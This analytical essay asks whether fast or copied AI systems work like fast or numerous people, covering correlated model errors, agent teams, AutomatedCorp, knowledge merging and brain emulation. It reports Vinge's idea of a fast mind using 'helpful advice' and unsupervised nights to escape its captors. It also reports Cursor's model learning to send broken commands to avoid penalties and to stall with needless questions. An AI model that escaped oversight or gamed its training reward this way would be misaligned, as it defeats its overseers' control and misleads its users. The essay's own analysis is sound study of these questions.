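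Reed's argument is therefore strongest when the work depends on people's reactions and the AI is cut off from those people. It is weaker once the AI is in contact with them. Reed made his Twilight Imperium plans before the game began. A player who thought 50 times faster would have 600 hours to think during a twelve-hour game and could make a new plan after every move. The other players would still surprise him, but he would learn much more from each surprise.

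### Reasoning from fast people to fast AI

A manager who says that a quick employee will finish in half the time is usually assuming that the employee's own work takes up all the time. The same reasoning works for an AI system, at any speed, when the system's own work takes up the time, as is nearly true of proving a theorem. It fails for a drug trial, where most of the time goes to other things, and it would fail for an equally fast person too.

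Conclusions about planning against a slower opponent are more reliable, because the fast thinker can plan during the opponent's delays. Vinge imagined being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that within some years of his own time he could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. Much smaller speed-ups would matter too. If a supervisor goes home at five and returns at nine the next morning, a system running at 50 times human speed gets the equivalent of 33 days to think. The system would still need the ability to find a way out, which a dog might lack however long it had to think.

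Conclusions drawn from thinking speed are least secure when they are about experience. Employers value the judgement of someone who has designed bridges for ten years partly because she has had time to see how her early bridges aged. At 50 times human speed, an AI system could do ten years of thinking about bridges in 73 days, but the first bridge it designed would probably not have been built by then.

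## Do a thousand copies work like a thousand people?

An operator can also use spare computation to run more instances, each at an ordinary speed. Bostrom calls the extreme case a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing person, group or machine across many very general fields. No single member has to be cleverer than a person. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system is especially good at tasks its members can split into parts and do at the same time.

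The idea comes from human organisations. A company with thousands of engineers can design an airliner, which nobody could do alone. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as the closest existing example of superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful. His book imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and science would presumably move very fast.

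Copies can divide up work as people do, and in some ways they work together better. A company that hires a thousand people quickly has to accept weaker candidates, but a thousand copies can all be copies of the best AI engineer it has. They share the same methods and use words the same way, so one copy can take over another's half-finished program after reading the notes.

But groups of people also benefit from their differences. When nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, different people try different ones, and one person often notices what another has missed. MegaEarth's geniuses would argue with each other. If they were replaced with 700,000 copies of Einstein, the copies might all share his doubts about quantum mechanics.

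### Duplicated work

Economists often assume that the output of *N* researchers working at the same time is proportional to

*N*^λ,

where λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, a thousand researchers produce a thousand times as much as one. If it is 0.7, they produce 126 times as much, and if it is 0.4, only 16 times.

This exponent appears in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, by Charles Jones (1995). Many models at the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this. In his model, λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. He also allows for ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones, but that would slow copies and people alike.

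The reasons for duplication matter more for the comparison. Rival firms often run similar research programmes because each hopes to get the patent first, and they keep their failures secret. Copies that work for one company have no such reason to repeat each other's work, which should raise λ. But people also duplicate work because several of them have the same idea, and that should happen more often among copies. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A manager can reduce the second by giving each copy a different part of the problem, if someone can identify the parts in advance.

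### Shared mistakes

A group's judgement depends on how independent its members' errors are. Suppose *n* judges each estimate some quantity, their errors are of similar size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. The variance of the average estimate is then the variance of a single judge's estimate multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *m* independent judges the multiplier would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

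effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between copies' errors, ρ, is 0.1, a thousand copies count as 1,000/100.9, or about 10 independent judges. A million copies also count as about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. If each copy is typically wrong by 10 percent, averaging a thousand independent estimates would reduce the error to about 0.3 percent, but with this correlation it falls only to about 3 percent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

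For copies of a single model, ρ can be far higher than 0.1. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven openly available models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times, with random sampling turned on. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repetition removed some random errors, but errors from misinterpreting an answer usually recurred.

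Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how another set of 71 models answered 14,042. In the second set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

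They also had 20 models rate how well people's CVs fitted a set of jobs, and simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes, but a second application improved an applicant's chances much less than it would have with independent employers.

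Several newer studies have calculated effective numbers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. In a simulation where the models erred independently, their majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases.

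The newest models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

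| Source | Panel | Average correlation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Ten judgements by one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Ten people | 0.08 to 0.16 (implied) | 4.0 to 5.8 |

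The last row is important because people share blind spots too, so a thousand people would not give a thousand independent opinions either. At the correlations it implies, they would count as only about 6 to 12 independent judges, while a thousand copies with the correlations that Zhang and Martinez found would count as 1 to 2. The real gap is probably smaller, because Kohli counts the majority's answer as correct. A mistake that most people make is therefore scored as correct, which makes people look more independent than they are. The studies also used different questions and models, so the comparison is rough.

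A panel can be useful even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that labelled products for online shops. Its effective number was only 2.6, yet it was more accurate than any single member. Raising a panel's effective number also doesn't always make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

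These studies also suggest which kinds of variety are useful. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions made almost no difference to the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their random seed, and adding the second version to the panel raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Giving copies different evidence might do more. If one copy reads a company's accounts and another interviews its former staff, the second may discover a fraud that extra copies reading the accounts would never have found.

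### Teams of agents

Groups can vote, but usually their members do different parts of a job. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues, mostly at Google, compared single AI agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, programming and a crafting game. They tried four kinds of team with models from three companies, for 260 combinations in all. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they discussed the task or followed instructions from a coordinating agent.

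On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. One agent could read the news about a merger while another searched official filings and a third studied the effect on operations. In the crafting game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. A single agent would look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the item. A typical team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, and the agents then had to message each other about what they had found.

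Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45 percent, adding agents usually made the results worse. On the programming tasks, where single agents solved 52 percent on average, every kind of team did slightly worse.

Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents roughly the same total computation, which is a fair way to compare methods of organising work. But a company that starts a thousand copies usually uses more computation than before, and may want the results sooner. In this study, a team that got the same answer in a quarter of the time would not count as an improvement. The largest teams had only four agents, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

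*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied something closer to a group of copies: teams in which one model plays every member. On questions in abstract algebra and formal logic, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell sharply as the team grew. Larger teams hurt accuracy less on philosophy questions, which depend more on knowledge. The smallest models did worse in a team of any size than alone. This study also used older models, and newer ones may coordinate better, but the results fit the pattern in humans, where committees are bad at carrying out one long deduction.

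### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A much larger group has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that they can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

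The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Shared errors did not prevent this because mathematics has a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If only one agent in 10,000 is right, it would lose a vote, but a program that checks proofs can identify its answer, and the wrong attempts only waste computation. If each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one success, and ten thousand almost certainly produce one.

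A checker doesn't remove blind spots from the search. If there is a 40 percent chance that the solution needs an idea no copy will have, the probability of success stays below 60 percent, however many copies try. OpenAI's staff tried to keep the agents from all searching in the same place. They told some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they collected the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the others.

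A crucial idea also came from people. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy was radically different from the one most of their colleagues were using. They developed it because they were willing to work in an unfashionable way, and ten thousand agents then had the time to complete it.

It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed, because the model was also new and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI did not report how a smaller group would have done. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to start from.

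The advantage of running many copies also depends on how good the check is. The proof checker Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the statement they wanted. Checks in other fields are often much weaker. Automatic software tests, for example, accept many solutions that a project's maintainers would reject. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and passing a test, and a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and passing anyway. A company that runs enough copies will find solutions that pass, but about two thirds of them will be wrong.

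### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

AI research lies somewhere between these cases. Experiments can show that an idea was wrong, but they require computation. How much faster would the research go if a company had a huge workforce of AI researchers but no more computation than before? Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks the reverse question, how badly a company would do with fewer and slower people, and describes three imaginary companies.

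| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

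NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times faster than a person, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. AutomatedCorp has proportionally fewer chips during that working time, so the total computation is the same for both companies.

Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, because it has a fifth as many staff, lacks the best ones, and has a fiftieth of the time. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should speed up progress by at least ten times, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp has to explain why SlowCorp would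 be so much slower, or accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland assume that extra researchers help less and less, which is why the number of researchers changes by a factor of 5 in the first step and 50 in the second. They set the exponent λ at about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers, and at 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The two steps therefore have nearly the same effect, since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2. If λ had stayed at 0.7, the effect of the second step would have been about 15. In the online discussion of *Slow corporations*, Greenblatt says that the lowest exponent he has heard of is about 0.4, which he believes came from studies of software engineering, so 0.3 is a cautious choice, at least for people.

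Most of the assumed advantage comes from speed. Fifty times the speed and an effective 3.2 times the staff make about 160 times as much labour, even before counting its higher quality. The guess for progress is much lower, at 20 times faster, because computation has not increased. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that running the AI researchers takes a fifth of the company's chips and that running them fast adds no cost. On current hardware, fast instances cost much more per token, so a real company might have to use fewer or slower researchers.

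One reader objected that AI companies have adapted to the amounts of labour and computation they have today. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and a normal training run would not finish within its week. SlowCorp would do terribly, but partly because its researchers would be using methods designed for a different kind of company. If AI research had always had so many chips and so little time, people would have developed faster training runs and automated more of their experiments. A fair comparison would use a SlowCorp from that world, and the reader had no idea how well it would do.

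Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a related worry in the essay, that extra labour might add little to AI research if companies have already balanced labour and computation. Wheat, for example, needs both land and water, and a farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its crop, while one with a hundred times as much gains very little. They answer that the computation available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless, and that no company could have bought researchers who think 50 times faster. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Our companies would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help.

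The growth in computation is a weak answer to the reader's objection, because it happened gradually and researchers had years to adapt. But the objection weakens the estimate for SlowCorp more than the idea of AutomatedCorp, whose staff, as the reader accepted, would have decades of working time to develop new methods. The objection mostly removes the reason for confidence in any particular number. If SlowCorp performs poorly partly because its methods are unsuitable, we can't use its performance to estimate how much AutomatedCorp would gain from better staff.

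Another reader thought that progress was limited by the number of experiments companies could run at close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew as computation did, so companies could not run many more such experiments than before. The ten-million-fold increase is therefore weak evidence about what happens when labour grows and the number of experiments doesn't. Greenblatt replied that the company could aim for a smaller model. He estimated that using about a thousand times less computation for training would set the company back by a little over four years of progress in algorithms, and it could then run many experiments at nearly full size. The reader agreed that this might work, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that was too weak to learn to reason.

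A third participant pointed out that many ideas look promising in small experiments and fail in large ones. Greenblatt agreed, but noted that some methods keep working. The transformer, the basic design of today's language models, for example, still works after enormous increases in size. AI companies probably know more than they publish about how often small experiments mislead. If small experiments often mislead, AutomatedCorp's speed-up could be well below 20 times. One sympathetic reader already preferred an estimate of 10, partly because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

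Greenblatt and Lifland accept that AI researchers who match the best humans individually could be worse as a group because they think too much alike, but they assume in their estimate that AutomatedCorp has overcome this. That may be their most generous assumption. AutomatedCorp has just one chip for each researcher, so its staff will have far more ideas than they can test and will need to choose well among them. If 200,000 copies share a mistaken hunch about which ideas are worth testing, a vote won't reveal the mistake, and they may never run the experiment that would reveal it.

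## Can copies pool what they learn better than colleagues can?

Suppose one researcher runs that experiment and finds the hunch was wrong. Her colleagues benefit only if she tells them and they take it in. She can email them the result, but her sense of which experiments to trust took years to acquire and will take years to teach, and some of it will be lost when she retires. If she were an AI, engineers might be able to give every copy the same lesson overnight.

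### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a society as a "collective brain" whose inventiveness depends largely on how many minds it contains and how freely ideas move between them. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) discusses two further influences: how accurately people pass on what they know and how much their ideas differ.

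Small losses in teaching add up. If each generation passes on 90 percent of what it knows, only about 35 percent is left after ten generations, unless people rediscover the rest. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned from one another built up culture under a wide range of conditions only when the accuracy of transmission was above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For other populations, the threshold was close to 1.

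Accurate teaching also takes time. Most students who don't go on to a doctorate never reach mathematics developed after 1900. People cope by specialising. In a model by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, someone whose brain can hold an amount *b* of knowledge can reach skill *b* in one field, or *b*/*M* in each of *M* fields. Specialists know more, but they have less in common and find it harder to work together.

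Copying weakens both limits. An exact copy keeps everything the original knew and needs no years of school. A model can also hold far more facts than a person, so a thousand copies could divide up the work and still share most of their knowledge. But this applies only to what the model knew before it was copied. The copies still have to pass on to each other whatever they learn afterwards.

### A firm made of copies

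The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew on Henrich's theory in a January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. Google could run a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineers, with all their judgement and unwritten knowledge, and spread the training cost across the copies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project.

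Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. Patel concludes that this would end the usual conflict between a firm and its staff, who may have their own aims or misjudge what matters. In a footnote, he admits that the conflict with shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

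The firm centres on "mega-Sundar", a model that sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn from customers and colleagues. Successful firms could then reproduce. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel doesn't think one AI firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need profits and losses to correct them. He is also only "25% sure" that firms of human-level AIs will work roughly like this.

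### Four ways to merge

Mega-Sundar depends on a good way of combining what separate copies have learned. The most exact method today averages gradients during training. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, which tells the training program how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error on some examples. Suppose *n* copies have the same weights *w*, and copy *i* computes a gradient *g*ᵢ from its own examples. The program then gives every copy the new weights

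*w* − *η*(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. If the copies have equal numbers of examples, the result is the same as if one copy had processed them all, so dividing up the work loses nothing.

But the copies have to exchange a number for every weight and end each exchange with identical weights. The method also needs a measure of error, so a manager's remark that a report "felt rushed" is no use until somebody turns it into a score. New training can also damage old skills. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers identified this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

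If copies have already trained separately, engineers can average their weights. Imagine a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by *a* × *b*. One copy has the weights 2 and 3, so it multiplies by 6. Another has 2.2 and 2.8, so it multiplies by 6.16. Averaging their weights gives 2.1 and 2.9, and the merged model works well because it multiplies by 6.09, which is close to both. A third copy has −2 and −3, so it also multiplies by 6, but averaging its weights with the first copy's gives 0 and 0, and that merged model always outputs 0. Large networks can likewise do the same job with very different weights, so averaging works best on models that started from the same trained weights and still have similar ones. Even then, averaging dilutes what the copies learned. If only one of a thousand copies changed a certain weight, the average keeps a thousandth of the change.

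Distillation avoids this problem by training one model on the outputs of other models of any weights or design. Suppose a thousand copies have each spent a year in a different hospital. Engineers could ask them many questions and train a single model on the answers. What one copy learned about a rare drug interaction would reach the new model only if a question brought it out, and the new model would also pick up the copies' mistakes.

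Shared notes are the simplest method, and they don't change the model's weights. One copy writes down a lesson, and others can read it within seconds. People can also read it, and delete it if it is wrong. But notes leave out whatever the writer can't put into words, and a good note doesn't help if the next copy doesn't look it up or applies it to the wrong case.

### Learning on the job

Within months, Patel was arguing that the models of the day didn't improve with practice, as his automated firm would need them to. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to use them to help produce his podcast. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things themselves, but a model that picked up his preferences during a session lost them when it ended. He compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching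 the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He puts even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Patel still expected copies to combine their knowledge once each could learn on the job, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he passes on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might work and then send what they learned to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. Patel thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant would probably see little that the others had missed.

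Rare problems show both the advantage and its limit. If a fault occurs in one case in 10,000 and each worker handles ten cases a day, a single worker meets it about once in a thousand working days, or four years, while a thousand workers meet it about once a day. A thousand people would discover it as soon as a thousand copies would, but the other 999 people, unlike the copies, would have to read a memo about it and remember it for years. A million copies would meet the fault about a thousand times a day, and the firm would learn nothing new from most of those encounters.

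Others were more optimistic about learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still described agents as unable to improve reliably from experience over long deployments.

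The company Cursor already does something like what Patel imagined, though only in the narrow job of programming. It retrains its model, Composer, on real users' sessions and can release a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often as a result, and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to send broken commands to avoid penalties, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. An update can spread such a trick to every copy, whereas in a human firm it might stay with one employee.

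### Do shared notes work?

Most research on learning after release leaves the weights fixed and lets agents use notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on 97 simulated banking requests, each presented four times. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and could write down a rule for next time. With this system, Mistral Large, an openly available model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When the agent also received the correct solution after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory.

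The notes helped other models too. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with notes from Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by about 7 points with notes from Mistral. But the notes came from the same requests that the agents then faced, so an agent could often succeed by looking up an old solution. Employees also handle requests that only resemble earlier ones.

Sharing records can save a lot of time without reducing the total number of attempts needed to learn. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their records reached a success rate of 62 percent after 50 questions each. A single agent needed 500 questions to do as well. The group took a tenth as many rounds but made the same total number of attempts.

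Notes can also get worse as agents revise them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 reasoning puzzles it had solved without notes, and had it update a set of general lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in one go from all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle. That sample is small, but over ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, average success fell from 58.5 percent without notes to 38.5 percent with them.

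Each revision can drop a detail, such as when a rule applies, and the next revision starts from the incomplete version. In another experiment, agents had full control over their notes, and all four models improved and then declined.

| Model | Success without notes | Best success with notes | Success after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
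| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Sonnet still finished 8 points above where it started, so the decline doesn't always cancel the gain. Keeping the original records often worked about as well as summarising them, though a firm with a million copies would soon have far more records than any instance could read.

A larger store also makes it harder to find the right lesson. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule for repairing one kind of program may end up in the instructions for repairing another. Personal information, such as one customer's allergy, also shouldn't become a rule for every customer. The system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) therefore keeps each user's constraints separate from lessons that could help others.

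Copies of one model may be better at pooling what they learn than a mixed group of models. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model did worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes contained the other model's own shortcuts. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) found that the best amount of memory also depends on the model. A firm that uses copies of a single model could work out the right amount once for all of them.

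*Continual Learning Exam* tests something closer to a real job. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23 percent of the tasks. These scores are low, but they don't measure how much the agents learned, because nobody ran the same agents without their notes for comparison.

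### What a firm of copies could do today

Patel's claims about copying staff don't depend on merging. A company can already start a thousand instances of its best agent, or set up the same team of agents for a thousand projects. The main obstacle is that current agents can't do every job in the firm.

Copies can also be better than colleagues at sharing lessons that fit in a sentence or two, such as that a supplier's website rejects dates in the American format. But Patel also expects the firm to preserve all the unwritten knowledge of millions of copies perfectly, and no existing method does that. Retraining comes closest, but it needs plenty of feedback that someone can turn into numerical scores. A new instance can start from another's complete saved state, but it then has only that one copy's history.

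Shared weights don't guarantee the harmony between managers and staff that Patel predicts. Copies may not compete for promotion. But if AI Sundar misunderstands what the shareholders want, 30,000 copies will probably misunderstand it in the same way, with no human middle manager to object. The shareholders would then need some way to supervise a workforce that knows far more than they do.

Even perfect merging might not produce the most inventive firm. Patel emphasises how many AIs there are and how well they share knowledge, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that very close connections can make a group conform and lose variety. Copies already tend to make the same mistakes, and merging them every night would remove many of the differences their separate experience produced. A firm could keep some groups apart for a while before pooling their results, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes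 problem.

It is now possible to copy part of a firm. People who imitate a successful company copy what they can see and may miss what made it work. Someone who copies an AI firm's weights, notes and software doesn't need to know why it succeeded. But they wouldn't copy its factories or contracts, and a hundred copies of the firm would compete for the same customers. If the original did well because nobody else sold anything similar, its copies would start without that advantage.

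## What can emulated human minds tell us about AI?

In Patel's automated firm, copies of the chief executive replace 30,000 middle managers. An AI could do Sundar Pichai's job well without having his memories, his ambitions or his loyalty to Google, though it is natural to picture the copies with all three. Unlike the managers at today's Google, those in the imagined firm can be copied at will and aren't human. When a prediction about such a firm sounds plausible, it is hard to tell which of these two differences it relies on.

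Whole brain emulation, the imaginary technology in Bostrom's example of a fast mind, would reproduce a person's character and memories from a detailed scan of their brain. The emulation's operator could then copy, save, reset and speed it up. This splits an inference from people to AI into two steps. The step from people to emulations introduces copying without changing the psychology, and the step from emulations to AI then changes the psychology while copying remains possible.

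### Copying a mind without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. A chatbot that has learned to write like you is at best a simulation, because an emulation would produce your next sentence by running a model of your brain cells.

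Engineers might be able to emulate a brain without a theory of the mind. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, engineers would need a record of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules for how each part's state changes over time. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Engineers who don't know how a brain produces ambition or the fear of death can't easily remove them, so an emulation would keep its human motives.

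The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, so human-level AI will arrive unless something prevents it. He expects "human-based" AI to keep the basic values of the people it came from, including the regrettable ones. When developers produce an AI through learning, they influence its values only indirectly, through the initial system, the learning method and the behaviour they reward.

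Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing someone's brain cells one by one with computer parts that respond identically. The person would behave normally throughout and notice nothing, so he finds it implausible that their consciousness would disappear. Predicting what emulations would do requires only the weaker assumption that they would act like the people they were copied from.

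### Hanson's age of em

In a 1994 essay, Hanson considers what would happen if emulations arrived before anyone could build human-level AI from scratch. An investor might offer an emulated contract lawyer a loan to make a copy of her, which the copy would repay from its earnings. She would agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living on what was left, and the copy could then accept the same offer. A few lawyers who reasoned this way could fill the profession with their copies and push wages down towards the cost of running a copy, even if every other lawyer refused. The argument depends on copying but very little on human motives, because a few capable people with unusual preferences would be enough.

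Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts what would happen if emulated human minds, or "ems", were cheap. It applies standard findings from physics, economics and other sciences, and usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. According to the book's introduction, the typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, and the economy might double every month or so. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience one or two thousand years in that time.

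Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so a subjective hour of its thinking costs about the same at any speed. With today's language models, however, faster text costs much more per token.

All the copies of one person form a "clan". Employers would mostly want copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, so the typical em would be a workaholic as able as an Olympic medallist or a head of state. Many would regularly split off a "spur", a copy that does a task lasting up to a few hours and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. At a thousand times human speed, a four-hour task takes about 14 seconds of outside time. The Age of Em predicts that most ems at any moment would be spurs. Spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody would learn from their work.

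Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses a similar idea in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, but with much less detail. His "digital people" are just like us, except that they can run at different speeds, live in virtual environments and copy themselves. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy try it for several years and see how the copy turned out. Karnofsky worries more that a ruler could program a virtual world to reset to an earlier state whenever somebody else was about to take power. Resetting would work on any minds that live in a computer, human or not, as long as the ruler controlled the computer.

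### Copies that act as one organism

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

A superorganism has an advantage partly because it can be more productive. Suppose an emulation does 10 units of work in her best hour but averages 5 an hour over an eight-hour day, and rests for the other 16 hours. A day of computation yields 40 units. If her employer saves her state just before her best hour, runs 24 copies for an hour each and then deletes them, the same amount of computation yields 240. Shulman expects this method to multiply productivity several times on short tasks, but it requires deleting enormous numbers of emulations. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted, while self-interested emulations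 would try to escape.

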